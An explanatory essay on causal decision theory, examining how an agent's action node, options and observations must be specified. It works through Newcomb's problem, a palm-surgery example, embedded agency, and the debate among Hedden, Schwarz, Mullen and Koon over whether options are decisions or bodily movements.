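# What causal decision theory leaves unspecified: the action, the options, the policies and the observations of a physical agent

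## What causal decision theory computes, and what it must be given first

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational agent chooses the option with the best expected causal consequences. An agent here is anything that makes choices in pursuit of goals, such as a person or a robot. Philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to puzzle cases in which an act is a sign of something good but does nothing to bring it about. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), holds that a rational agent chooses the option whose choice would be the best news.

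Both theories rank options, but someone has to list the options first. A user of CDT also has to say where the agent's action sits in the causal order of the world. In textbook cases, both are given. The hiker can turn left or right, and the contestant can take one box or two. Both are harder to specify for a physical agent. When a robot arm lifts a cup, a program runs, transistors switch, current flows, a motor turns and a gripper closes. It is not obvious which of these events is the action, what else the robot could have done, or what exactly it had observed beforehand. Philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers have made conflicting proposals on all of these questions.

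### Expected utility and the word "if"

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in something, expressed as a probability. A utility is a number representing how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that option.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He overlooks the effect of studying on his chance of passing. Suppose passing has a utility of 100, failing has a utility of 0, and studying lowers his utility by 10. His credence in passing is 0.8 if he studies and 0.4 if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying has 0.4 × 100 = 40.

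One reading of "the probability of passing *if* he studies" is the conditional probability P(passing | studying), which is the probability that he both studies and passes divided by the probability that he studies. But conditional probabilities measure evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

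EDT takes the ready answer anyway. Where a is an action, x is what the agent has observed, o ranges over outcomes and u(o) is the utility of an outcome, the evidential value of a is

Σₒ P(o | A = a, x) · u(o)

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which evidential decision theory (EDT) and CDT lead to different choices. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. An opaque box holds 1,000,000 dollars if a predictor, right 99 percent of the time, expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The prediction was made before the agent chooses. Conditional on taking only the opaque box, the million is 99 percent likely to be there, so one-boxing has an evidential value of 990,000 dollars. Two-boxing has an evidential value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. A follower of EDT therefore takes only the opaque box, while a follower of CDT takes both because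 the choice cannot change whether the million is there.

### Two forms of causal decision theory

One way to make the "if" causal goes back to David Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981). Lewis built the causal facts into the states of the world over which the agent is uncertain. A dependency hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, settles in full detail which of the matters important to the agent are causally affected by his "present acts", which are not, and in what way. Write K for such a hypothesis, Cr(K) for the agent's credence in it, and V(A & K) for how good it would be for option A and hypothesis K both to hold. Then

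U(A) = Σ_K Cr(K) · V(A & K)

Newcomb's problem needs only two dependency hypotheses: the opaque box is full whatever the agent takes, or it is empty whatever the agent takes. Let q be the credence that it is full. The expected payoff of one-boxing, in dollars, is q × 1,000,000. The expected payoff of two-boxing is q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000, which simplifies to q × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by 1,000 dollars for every value of q.

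Philosophers have argued for decades over whether that is the right answer. A separate issue is that the options enter Lewis's formula twice, once as the things it ranks and once inside the states it sums over. Lewis could not use just any states. If the states group possible worlds by how good they are, every act has the same expected utility. Dependency hypotheses solve this problem, but their definition mentions the agent's "present acts", so nobody can list the K's without first knowing what the acts are.

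The other form uses causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables (nodes) joined by arrows from causes to effects, with a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. A variable's direct and indirect causes are upstream of it, and its effects are downstream. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined an operation on these graphs called an intervention. The intervention do(A = a) sets the variable A to the value a, cuts the arrows into A, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. One then recomputes everything downstream of A. Upstream variables keep the probabilities they had, because forcing A to a value gives no evidence about its usual causes.

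The causal value of an action is then

U(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(A = a), x) · u(o)

and a follower of CDT picks the a for which this is largest. The variable A on which one intervenes is the action node. The only change from the evidential formula is that do(A = a) has replaced A = a. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, whose own theory competes with CDT, apply this formula to Newcomb's problem with a graph in which the agent's predisposition is upstream of her act. Setting the act to one-boxing severs it from the predisposition, so the contents of the box stay as they were, and the verdict matches that of Lewis's sum. They add that any other way of formalising CDT will give the same result as long as it respects the same facts about what is causally independent of what.

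Yudkowsky and Soares's statement of the rule is also useful because it shows the rule's inputs. The agent picks from a finite set of actions and has received one observation history out of a set of possible ones. It has a probability distribution and a graph in which one variable represents its act and another represents its observations. Yudkowsky and Soares expressly leave aside how anyone would construct the graph from observation and experiment, and refer the reader to Pearl. They simply assume the action set, the observation set and the two variables.

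### The palm-surgery example

Nate Soares breaks the calculation into steps in his essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. He imagines a fortune teller who really can read people's destinies from their palms. People with good fortunes mostly end up happy, and the question is whether a client should have surgery on her palm to get a good fortune.

The graph has four nodes. *Surgery?* is a program implementing the agent, and it outputs yes or no. *Destiny* is good or bad, with even odds. *Fortune* is good whenever the agent has the surgery, and otherwise matches Destiny. The payoff is 100 dollars with a good destiny and 10 dollars with a bad one, less 10 dollars for the surgery if the agent has it. Soares's procedure then runs as follows:

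1. Identify the action node.
2. Identify the available actions.
3. Identify the payoff node.
4. For each action, set the action node to that action and work out the expected payoff.
5. Take the action with the highest expected payoff.

Setting Surgery? to yes gives a payoff of 90 dollars with a good destiny and 0 with a bad one, for an average of 45 dollars. Setting it to no gives 100 or 10 dollars, for an average of 55, so the agent keeps its palm as it is. The surgery would have produced a good fortune, but there is no arrow from Fortune to the payoff.

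Steps 4 and 5 are arithmetic, but Soares takes the answers to the first three from the description of the case, and different answers can change the result. If Destiny is the action node, with "good" and "bad" as the actions, the procedure recommends having a good destiny, which beats a bad one by 90 dollars. If Fortune is the action node, the two actions tie, because the payoff does not depend on Fortune. If the action node is Surgery? again but there is a third option, selling one's appointment to somebody else for 20 dollars, that option comes out best, with 75. The calculation can be carried out in every version. Anyone who knows what people can and cannot do will see that Destiny is the wrong node, but the graph does not contain that knowledge.

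Common sense may rule out having a good destiny as an action, but sensible candidates can also lead to different recommendations. In the example, Surgery? is both the output of a program and the operation the agent pays for. Suppose we split these into two nodes. The program books the operation, and the clinic then performs it four times in five. Otherwise the clinic cancels, charges nothing and pays the agent 60 dollars in compensation. If the action node is the operation itself, having it is still worth 45 dollars and not having it is worth at least 55, so the agent should not have it. If the action node is the booking, then booking is worth 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 115 = 59 dollars, against 55 for not booking, so the agent should book. Either node could reasonably be called "what the agent does". Most people would probably say that the booking is the real choice because the agent does not control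 the cancellations, but that is a substantive judgement about agency that the procedure does not supply.

### The charge that the theory is underspecified

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made this complaint explicit in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where they called CDT "underspecified". They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, and wanted a formal account of what it would mean for a machine to make good decisions. Pearl's method requires a graph in which a single node represents the agent's action, and it is not obvious how to construct one. In an accurate description of the world, the action arises from a collection of transistors, neurons or particles and is not itself a basic ingredient.

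They concede that it seems possible to draw a boundary around some part of a world-model and call that part the action. But they expect difficulty where the line between agent and environment blurs, as with an agent spread over several machines. They also doubt that a model that leaves out the transistors could still represent side effects such as overheating. These are reasons to think the task is hard, but they fall well short of proving it impossible.

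Soares and Fallenstein criticize CDT for leaving things unspecified, but they openly leave two of those things unspecified themselves. The first is the set of actions. A deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic world will select exactly one action, which raises the question of what other actions it "could have taken". They call this question hard and set it aside because "action identification is not the focus of this paper". They take the set of actions as given and ask only how to evaluate each one. Later, when they consider choices that depend on what the agent sees, they also take the set of observations as given.

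The same charge applies to CDT's rivals. Soares and Fallenstein note that EDT also needs a set of actions and some way to express the event that the agent takes each of them. They criticise updateless decision theory, the alternative they favour, on the same grounds. Its graphical form requires a node for the agent's whole algorithm, and they think such a graph is significantly harder to construct than one for CDT.

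Still, a user of EDT only has to be able to state a proposition to condition on it, whereas a user of CDT has to place a variable among causes and effects before intervening on it, because the variable's position determines which arrows to cut. The result in the booking example depended on this placement. In return, intervening avoids a problem with conditioning. An agent who is certain that she will not take some action assigns it probability zero, so a probability conditional on it is zero divided by zero. An intervention sets the value directly and avoids this division, provided that the graph has a rule for what follows from each value.

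### Why the world has no marked inputs and outputs

In most applications nobody notices the missing boundary, because the set-up provides one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary agents. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so it is in effect a function from button presses to pixels. His options are the button presses, and he can try them out in his head and choose the one with the best result. He is outside the game, so he doesn't have to work out which part of it is him.

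Emmy has no controller and lives inside the world she is trying to improve, so which action she takes is one more fact about her environment. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which embedded agents like her differ from Alexei: they lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of parts similar to the rest of the world. The lack of channels is the most directly relevant to CDT. Decision theorists and AI researchers typically write the problem of choice as maximising f(a) over a set of actions, where f maps actions to results. This assumes that someone has already disentangled the world enough to see results as a function of actions.

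The four features also interact. A world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, a decision might steer one of them or both. Demski and Garrabrant say this depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself", but that doesn't help much in deciding where to draw it.

Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 report by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell on a genetic algorithm, a program that develops designs through repeated variation and selection. Run on physical hardware, the algorithm produced a design that used the circuit tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. On a simulated circuit board, it would have evolved an oscillating circuit. Anyone drawing a causal graph of the physical system in advance would probably have assumed that the circuit was isolated from its surroundings and left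 those signals out.

### Is stating the problem the modeller's job?

A natural reply for a causal decision theorist is that the theory ranks options within a stated problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the task of decision theory with the words "Given a set of options constituting a decision problem". Whoever applies the theory must state the problem, and a bad model leads to bad advice under any theory. Newton's laws likewise do not specify which bodies an engineer should include in her calculation, and nobody calls mechanics underspecified on that account.

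The reply is correct, but whether it is enough depends on what the theory is used for. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, grants that one can perhaps ignore the question of options in an abstract study of decision problems, but not when the theory is meant to model an actual agent. If the model is meant to explain what people do, a hiker's credences and utilities are not enough to predict which way she walks, because one also needs to know which ways are open to her. If it is meant to guide people, a wrong list of options yields wrong guidance. For example, if the list includes "lift off into the sky", the hiker may count as irrational for staying on the ground. Some philosophers also use decision theory to define what it is to have certain beliefs and desires. Such a definition refers to what the agent would choose from a set of alternatives, so it is incomplete until those alternatives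 are specified.

Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that takes a description of an environment, and of one of the agents within it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. The procedure must mark the nodes itself, because no modeller does so beforehand.

Some causal decision theorists have discussed what an agent's options are. Schwarz's blog post *What are our options?* quotes Lewis's definition, on which the options are, roughly, the most specific propositions that the agent can make true "at will". Schwarz objects that this lets options include facts the agent has no control over. Someone who can raise her hand at will can also, at will, make it true that she raises her hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, given that Caesar did cross it. The longer proposition is more specific, so it replaces the shorter one as her option. If she is on a quiz show where raising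 a hand is a bet that Caesar crossed, her option already includes the fact she is betting on, so raising her hand comes out best however much she doubts that fact. Schwarz tries to repair the definition, but he also points out in *Objects of Choice* that Lewis never explained "at will", and it is even harder to say what the phrase would mean for a robot.

Everyday uses of decision theory aren't suspect because of this, and Schwarz thinks simplified tables usually do no harm. A table that lists only left and right for the hiker omits countless other options, such as trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the omissions rarely affect the verdict. What the theory leaves unspecified matters when reasonable ways of specifying it lead to different choices, as they did with the clinic that cancels.

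Soares and Fallenstein remark near the end of their paper that even someone content with causal reasoning would still have to specify what causal decision theory leaves open. Which of the many physical events between an agent's deliberation and its movement should we intervene on? How can a single node represent an action made up of thousands of smaller events? When a transistor breaks or a cosmic ray flips a bit, is the fault part of the agent's action, its causes or its effects? What has the agent observed, rather than merely registered in its hardware? A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible observation. If the agent is to choose a policy, which ones are available to it?

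## Are an agent's options bodily movements or decisions?

A woman at an auction decides to bid, tries to raise her hand, and raises it. CDT could rank any of these as an option. Lewis (1981) defines options as the most specific propositions that the agent can make true at will, without explicitly specifying whether they are about decisions, attempts or movements. He also requires the options to form a partition, a set of propositions exactly one of which is true in any possible world.

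In the quiz-show example, "I raise my hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon" replaces "I raise my hand" as an option. This causes a wider problem for the definition than one bad bet. The agent can add any fact outside her control to any of her options in the same way, so all of them include the crossing. None of them covers the worlds in which Caesar stayed in Gaul, so, as Schwarz points out, they don't form a partition. As a result, nothing satisfies Lewis's definition in many ordinary situations.

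Schwarz thinks we can't solve the problem by reading "making true" as causing and pointing out that nobody today causes Caesar to do anything. "I raise my hand" is logically equivalent to "I have a hand, and either I have no hand or I raise it". The bidder doesn't cause herself to have a hand, so on this reading raising it would not be an option either. He thinks the problem is that Lewis ignored what the agent is unsure of. If she is certain that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, all her options can harmlessly entail that he did. Schwarz therefore proposed that no option may entail a fact that the agent neither controls nor is certain of.

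Schwarz later withdrew this repair. In *What are our options? (again)*, he imagines Bob, who rightly suspects that the button in front of him is a light switch. Bob wins a prize if he presses it and it is a light switch, or if he leaves it alone and it is not. "Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch" seems to be something he can make true, and it doesn't entail any uncontrollable fact that he is unsure of, so the repaired definition counts it as an option. This option comes out best because it is certain to win the prize, but Bob still doesn't know whether to press.

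### Acts that an agent might fail to perform

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, starts from the fact that one can calculate an expected utility for any proposition. The proposition that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, but nobody ought to bring it about, because nobody can. The obvious remedy is to count as options only what the agent can do.

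Hedden's example of a hiker shows that this is not enough. Jane comes to a raging creek and can ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream or turn back. She is able to get across, but the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she has serious doubts. Suppose that reaching the other side is worth 100 to her, turning back 20 and drowning −1,000, and that her credence in making it across is 0.7. Trying to ford the creek scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−1,000) = −230, so she ought to turn back. But if fording the creek is one of her options, it scores higher than turning back. Fording includes reaching the other side, so the probability that she drowns, given that she fords the creek, is zero, and fording scores 100.

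Hedden thinks Lewis must count fording the creek as one of Jane's options. Schwarz replies that Hedden misreads Lewis. "Jane fords the creek" entails that she is strong enough to do so. If this proposition belonged to a partition of options, another option would have to cover the worlds where she is too weak, and Jane cannot make herself too weak at will. Lewis's definition errs in the opposite direction, by leaving her with no options.

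Schwarz's example shows that even a tiny doubt about whether one can raise an arm can cause trouble. Suppose someone is nearly sure that she has working arms, but has a credence of 0.01 that she is an armless brain in a vat with illusory experiences. Being a brain in a vat has a utility of −1,000, raising an arm lowers utility by 1, and nothing else matters. If she raises her arm, she is not a brain in a vat, so raising it has an expected utility of −1. If she leaves it down, she may still be a brain in a vat, with probability 0.01, so the expected utility is 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10. Raising her arm has the higher expected utility merely because a brain in a vat could not do it, which is an absurd reason to raise it. Schwarz notes that the problem affects causal as well as evidential decision theory, if the causal theorist calculates the probability of each outcome on the supposition that the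 agent performs the act.

Lewis's own formula avoids the absurd recommendation only because it yields no recommendation. It sums over dependency hypotheses, and on one of these she is a brain in a vat. "She raises her arm and is an armless brain in a vat" is a contradiction, which has no value to weight, so the sum is undefined. Leaving out that term gives 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, which leads to the absurd recommendation again.

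An intervention on a causal graph gives a different result again. The intervention do(arm = raised) cuts the arrow from the vat to the arm and leaves the credence in the vat at 0.01. If the graph has a rule that assigns a utility of −1,001 to the impossible combination, raising the arm scores −11 and correctly ranks below the alternative, which scores −10. But intervening doesn't help in the creek case if the action node is "Jane gets across", because the intervention puts her on the far bank regardless of the current.

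Trying to raise an arm avoids this difficulty, because even a brain in a vat can try. If the attempt reduces utility by 1 either way, its expected utility is −11 on every version of the theory. This makes it tempting to treat the agent's options as earlier events in her mind rather than outward acts.

### Hedden's argument that options are decisions

Hedden is concerned with what he calls the subjective "ought", which depends on what the agent believes. If you give a friend with a headache some pills that you justifiably believe to be painkillers, you do what you subjectively ought to do, even if the pills are rat poison. Hedden gives this "ought" three roles. It should guide the agent, in the sense that she is typically in a position to know what she ought to do. It should determine when she deserves praise or criticism. And it should allow others to predict and explain the behaviour of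 fully rational agents, because they do what they subjectively ought to do.

From these jobs he derives three constraints:

- *Ability*: something is an option for an agent only if she is able to do it.
- *Belief*: something is an option for her only if she believes that she is able to do it.
- *Supervenience*: if something is an option for her, it is an option for any agent with the same beliefs and desires.

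The creek case supports the belief constraint. To support supervenience, Hedden adds a doppelgänger, Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires as Jane and also faces a creek, but is unable to ford it. If options were what an agent can do, Jane ought to wade in and Twin Jane ought to go home, and neither could tell from her own beliefs and desires which applied to her. If both went home, Jane would be irrational and her twin would not. Anyone predicting their behaviour would have to expect two people in the same state of mind to act differently.

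Counting whatever the agent *believes* she can do as an option violates the ability constraint, since people overestimate themselves. Counting what she *knows* she can do satisfies the ability and belief constraints but not supervenience, because Jane could know that she can cross while her twin falsely believes it. Mullen's *Options for Decision Theory* (2018) gives a more direct counterexample to combining ability with belief. You face three levers and may pull only one. You can pull the first or the second, but you are certain that you can pull only the second or the third. Pulling the first or third would be excellent, and pulling the second would be terrible. The second is the only lever you rightly believe you can pull, so on this view it is your only option and you ought to pull it, which is clearly wrong.

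Hedden proposes that options are decisions. On his official definition, a set of options for agent S at time t is a set of mutually exclusive propositions of the form "S decides at t to φ", where φ is an action and S is able to bring about each proposition. The set must also be maximal, meaning that it includes every proposition of this form that S can bring about and that is incompatible with all the other members. "Decides to φ" means *only* decides to φ, so deciding to accept an invitation to write a paper is a different option from deciding to accept it and then write the paper.

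Whether decisions satisfy the constraints depends on what it takes to be able to make one. Hedden does not commit to an answer, but his main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that you can make any decision you don't believe would be ineffective. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this view. Someone offers you a large sum if you decide now to drink a mildly harmful toxin later, and will pay even if you never drink it. It seems you can't win the money, because you know you would change your mind once you had it. If Bratman is right, an agent's beliefs determine which decisions she can make. Jane and Twin Jane then have the same options, and each can know what her options are as long as she knows what she believes.

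Hedden adds two cases in which ranking decisions gives better advice. In one, you would like to stay home from church, but you believe that God punishes people who decide to skip it and spares those who oversleep. Suppose staying home has a utility of 10, the punishment has a utility of −100, and you think that if you stayed home, there is only a 5 percent chance it would be because you had decided to. Staying home then has an evidential expected utility of 10 − 5 = 5, compared with 0 for attending, while deciding to stay home has −90. CDT also favors staying home, by 10, if it intervenes on staying home itself. The decision is upstream of that intervention, so its probability doesn't change, and the punishment is equally likely whether you stay home or go.

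In Hedden's other case, a professor can accept or decline an invitation to write a paper. Accepting and writing the paper would be best, but she believes that if she accepts, she will procrastinate and never write it, which would be worst. If her options are accepting and declining, she ought to decline. But if they are accepting and writing, accepting without writing, and declining, she ought to accept and write, which she can't do if she declines. Hedden's definition gives her only one set of options, the decisions she can make now, and the best of these is to decline. On Bratman's view, she can't decide to accept and write, because she believes she wouldn't follow through.

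### Sobel, Weirich, Joyce and Mullen

Jordan Howard Sobel, Paul Weirich and James Joyce had already made similar proposals, in terms of trying, intending or deciding. Schwarz mentions a point Weirich stresses, that people often decide now what they will do later, so the immediate result of choosing is an intention and not a movement. Sometimes the benefit lies in the decision itself, as when someone makes up her mind just so that she can stop worrying. Sobel required an agent to be certain that she can take each of her options. He reconciled this with the ability constraint by stipulating that a rational agent is certain that she can do something only if she can. Schwarz sees no reason to accept this stipulation.

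Mullen also requires you to be certain that you can perform an option, and argues for this with another pair of levers. Each pays 100 dollars when pulled, but the second sometimes jams, and your credence that it is jammed is 0.5. The two options tie, because you get 100 dollars given that you pull either lever, but obviously you should pull the first. Even a credence of 0.01 in a jam would be a reason to prefer the first, so believing that you can pull the second is not enough. Mullen allows doubts that apply equally to every option, such as the chance of a heart attack in the next few seconds, because they don't change the ranking.

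On Mullen's view, an agent's options are typically the decisions that she is certain she can make. But she can be wrong about this, as when a smoker is sure that he can decide to quit but can't. Mullen responds by dropping the ability constraint on options and applying the principle that "ought" implies "can" at a later stage. He says the agent ought to do "as much as she can of the best option". On his simple model, deciding to pull a lever is part of trying to pull it, and trying is part of pulling. If pulling is best and the agent can get only as far as trying, she ought to try. If she can't do any part of the best option, there is nothing she ought to do.

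This explains how the theory can make sense of mistaken agents, but not why their options should be decisions. As Mullen says, one could combine the same rule with outward acts. He chooses decisions because treating outward acts as the options gives the wrong verdicts in particular cases.

The case is harder when the agent is unsure whether she can even decide. Mullen's Brenda stands at a creek and is 50–50 on whether a demon will strike her down just as she is about to decide to ford it. If we evaluate her decision to ford by assuming that she makes it, we also assume that no demon has struck, so the calculation ignores the danger. This is the same mistake as in the earlier creek and vat cases, but about deciding rather than acting. (John Pollock discusses a similar problem about acts that one may fail to perform.) Mullen moved from acts to decisions because acts can fail. Since decisions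 can fail too, he adds a further option for such cases, the counterfactual "if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would decide to ford it". This can be true whether or not there is a demon, so the calculation includes the danger. But a conditional of this kind is not something that anybody does, and Mullen accepts that an option then need not resemble an action.

### Demons, angels and imps

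Harry Frankfurt introduced cases of this kind in a 1969 paper on moral responsibility. In his original example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and will step in if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones performs it for his own reasons, so Black never has to act. The usual question is whether Jones is responsible for what he did even though he couldn't have done anything else. For Hedden, the problem is that the decisions an agent can make seem to depend on who is watching her, which is not part of her beliefs and desires.

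Hedden considers a demon that will strike an agent down if she is about to make the decision that looks best to her. It isn't true that she ought to make that decision, since she can't, or that she ought to make any other, since the others all look worse. Hedden concludes that there is nothing she ought to do. He holds that agents facing such demons cannot exercise their rational capacities, and that the rational "ought" does not apply to them. For all other agents, he says, beliefs and desires do determine the options.

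Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, replies with an example. A man with some savings can decide to invest them wisely, decide to buy a dozen lottery tickets, or decide to jump into a woodchipper. His guardian angel cares about his health but not his finances. If he were about to choose the woodchipper, she would redirect the signals in his brain to make him deliberate between the other two. He doesn't want to die but has a bit of a gambling problem, so he buys the tickets and the angel does nothing. Hedden's account wrongly implies that her mere presence excuses him from the demands of rationality. He could have invested the money, and it is fair to criticise him for not doing so. The angel removes only the woodchipper option, so he has two options while an unguarded man in the same mental state has three, which means that options don't supervene on mental states.

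Koon reports that Hedden narrowed his position in a 2015 book, so that the "ought" fails to apply only if the demon blocks the option that looks best to the agent. This deals with the angel, who blocks the worst option. Koon then replaces her with an imp who will let the man gamble but will stop him from deciding to invest. If the "ought" does not apply here, the man could pass up the lottery tickets and jump into the woodchipper without doing anything he ought not to do. Koon thinks we must still be able to say that he ought not to jump and that he ought to choose the best remaining option.

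Hedden could give up the claim that duplicates have the same options and keep the claim that whenever the "ought" applies to two duplicates, they ought to do the same thing. The angel is not a counterexample to that claim, because the guarded and the unguarded man both ought to invest. As for the imp, Hedden already accepts that an agent can deserve criticism without having failed to do what she ought. He says the professor's weakness of will may be a defect even though she is right to decline, and he could say that jumping into a woodchipper shows a similar defect. But this would be a retreat from his aim of using a single "ought" for evaluation.

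The imp case is also a problem for Mullen's theory. Investing is still the man's best option, and he can't even decide to do it, so on this theory there is nothing he ought to do. Mullen adds, provisionally, that an agent ought not to take any option that scores worse than another. This rules out the woodchipper, but also the lottery tickets.

In one of Schwarz's cases, the demon swaps decisions. If you are about to decide to turn left, it makes you decide to turn right, and vice versa. You have good reason to turn left, so a rational agent in your position will end up deciding to turn right, the option with the lower expected utility. Schwarz is inclined to exclude all such cases by confining decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. That is close to Hedden's response, but Schwarz rejects the claim that an agent's mental state fixes what she can decide, because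 he thinks the mere possibility of such demons refutes it.

### Koon's argument from dying duplicates

The angel costs the gambler one option. Koon goes on to argue that the ability and supervenience constraints together would leave everyone with none. He first weakens supervenience, so that it concerns an agent's total internal mental state and not just her beliefs and desires. The argument then runs:

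1. For any agent and any time t, there could be a duplicate, in the same total internal mental state at t, who ceases to exist immediately afterwards.
2. Such a duplicate cannot exercise at t any of the options she appears to have.
3. By the ability constraint, she has no options at t.
4. So for any agent and any time, there could be a duplicate with no options.
5. By the supervenience constraint, an agent has no options at t if there could be a duplicate with none.
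6. So no agent has any options at any time.

Koon makes an exception for godlike agents who can act instantaneously. For all other agents the conclusion is absurd, so we must reject one of the constraints. Koon keeps the ability constraint, because without it the theory would imply that we should do things we cannot do, such as curing cancer in the past.

Step 1 assumes only that an agent's mental state at one moment doesn't determine what happens to her in the next. It doesn't require demons, because an unseen bus or a bolt of lightning could also intervene. Hedden has suggested that knowledge might be among the mental states that fix an agent's options. This could distinguish the duplicates, since one who is about to die cannot know that she will survive. Koon objects that this makes supervenience trivial, because what someone knows depends on the state of the whole universe. Another possible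 reply is to compare duplicates over a short stretch of time instead of at an instant. But if the stretch includes the decision, there is nothing left to choose, and if it ends before the decision, the bus can arrive just afterward.

Step 2 relies on the fact that deciding takes time. Hedden has said in another context that ideally rational agents would need no time to meet the requirements of rationality, and that humans fall short of this ideal through no fault of their own. Koon answers that this is irrelevant, because he concludes that people have no options, rather than that they are imperfectly rational, and an ideal agent's speed does not give humans options.

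Step 3 may be the weak point, because "able" has more than one meaning. Mullen distinguishes a general ability, a competence that depends on the agent's internal makeup, from a specific ability, which also requires suitable circumstances. The tennis player Andy Murray keeps his general ability to serve when he is far from any court. In the general sense, the doomed duplicate is able to decide, since she has the same competence as anyone else in her state of mind, so step 3 fails. The guarded gambler would likewise keep his third option. Hedden could adopt the general sense, but he would have to accept that an agent sometimes ought to make a decision that something is about to prevent. He calls the principle that "ought" implies "can" non-negotiable, and presumably means "can" in the circumstances. Mullen thinks that only specific abilities matter for options, because serving is not an option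 for Murray without a court.

Mullen's own theory blocks step 3 in another way. If an option need only be a decision that the agent is certain she can make, the dying duplicate has the same options as everyone else in her state of mind, but there is nothing she ought to do. This also answers Koon's reason for keeping the ability constraint. An agent who is sure that she can cure cancer last Tuesday has no obligation to do so, because she ought to do only as much of it as she can. The argument from duplicates therefore damages Hedden's particular set of constraints much more than the general idea that options depend on the agent's point of view.

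Finally, Hedden could resist step 5 by restricting supervenience to agents to whom the "ought" applies, as he did with the demons. Someone who will die before she can decide anything is an even better candidate for exemption than someone whose best option is blocked. With this restriction, the rest of us still have options. But whether the "ought" applies to an agent would then depend on whether, say, a bus or lightning is about to kill her. She can't find that out by examining her own mind, and Hedden wanted rational requirements to depend only on the agent's mental state.

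Koon thinks that the doppelgänger case is persuasive for reasons other than supervenience. Even if Twin Jane were alone in the universe, the "ought" would fail to guide her properly if she falsely believed that she could cross. On Koon's view, Hedden's three jobs require transparency, which means that an agent believes something to be an option for her exactly when it is. Transparency entails supervenience, but no agent's options are fully transparent to her, because what we can do depends partly on a future that we can't foresee. So we can ask at most that, on a theory of options, agents are seldom wrong about what their options are. Koon argues that decisions have no advantage over simple bodily movements by that test, and that people may often know better which movements they can make than which decisions they can make.

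### Options as combinations of movements

Koon instead identifies options with exhaustive combinations of atomic movements. He starts with the smallest bodily units that the agent consciously controls at time t, which for humans are typically single muscles or mental faculties. An atomic movement specifies exactly what the agent will do with one such unit over a short interval after t. An exhaustive combination assigns one atomic movement to every unit she controls. Her options are all the combinations that she is able to perform as a whole, since she may be able to make either of two movements but not both together.

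These options exclude one another, since any two of them differ in what at least one muscle or faculty does. There is also only one way to list them, so Koon avoids the professor's conflicting obligations without restricting options to decisions. The agent's limitations determine how fine-grained the options are. If she can't choose between moving her hand six micrometres and seven, these are not separate options. She gets a new set of options as soon as she is psychologically capable of changing any component of the last one.

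A drawback of this definition is that it gives the agent an enormous number of options. Setting off for Damascus with the left foot and setting off with the right are different options, and each has countless versions depending on what the fingers are doing. Koon admits this, but replies that decisions are just as numerous, because there is a possible decision for each way of positioning each part of the body. The definition would also pick out no options for a robot without a substitute for conscious control.

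A more serious difficulty is that the arm-raising problem remains, because contracting a muscle entails having one. If the agent has a credence of 0.01 that she is an armless brain in a vat, then every combination in which her arm muscles contract rules out the vat and scores −1, as before. Koon does want a further constraint, on which something is an option only if the agent's evidence supports the belief that she can do it. This lets him criticise people who miss their best option because they were careless with the evidence. But someone with a credence of 0.99 in having arms has plenty of support for that belief, and the remaining 0.01 is enough to cause the problem. Koon also mentions an agent who believes, but isn't certain, that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon. She can, so the theory may imply that she is wrong to stay put. Koon says Hedden gave up the belief constraint because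 he could find no answer to this objection. Requiring certainty, as Mullen does, answers it, but few outward movements would then count as options.

Schwarz draws a different moral and proposes that options are special propositions that do not describe an act or a decision at all.

### The view from psychology

Philosophers have not settled the matter since. *Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference abstract, still calls philosophical work on options scarce and mostly normative, and sets out to describe what people actually choose among. Economists often treat options as things in the world, so someone picking a restaurant chooses from every restaurant in town, including those she has never heard of. The abstract proposes instead that an option is a way of behaving that a person represents to herself, that she would guide, and that she thinks is feasible for her.

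Treating options as representations explains why people choose from short lists although the world offers endless possibilities, since a mind can form only a limited number of representations. One could also get a shorter list by starting with the restaurants in town and removing those the agent doesn't know, but the abstract gives the counterexample of a painter who, in working out what to paint, imagines something new rather than selecting from what already exists.

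This view, like Hedden's, places options in the mind, but the agent usually represents an outward course of behaviour, not a decision. She doesn't have to be able to carry it out, as long as she thinks it is feasible. If "ford the creek" is on Jane's list because she thinks she would probably make it, and she evaluates it under that description, her calculation again leaves out the chance of drowning. People may well make this mistake, so it is no objection to a description of how they choose.

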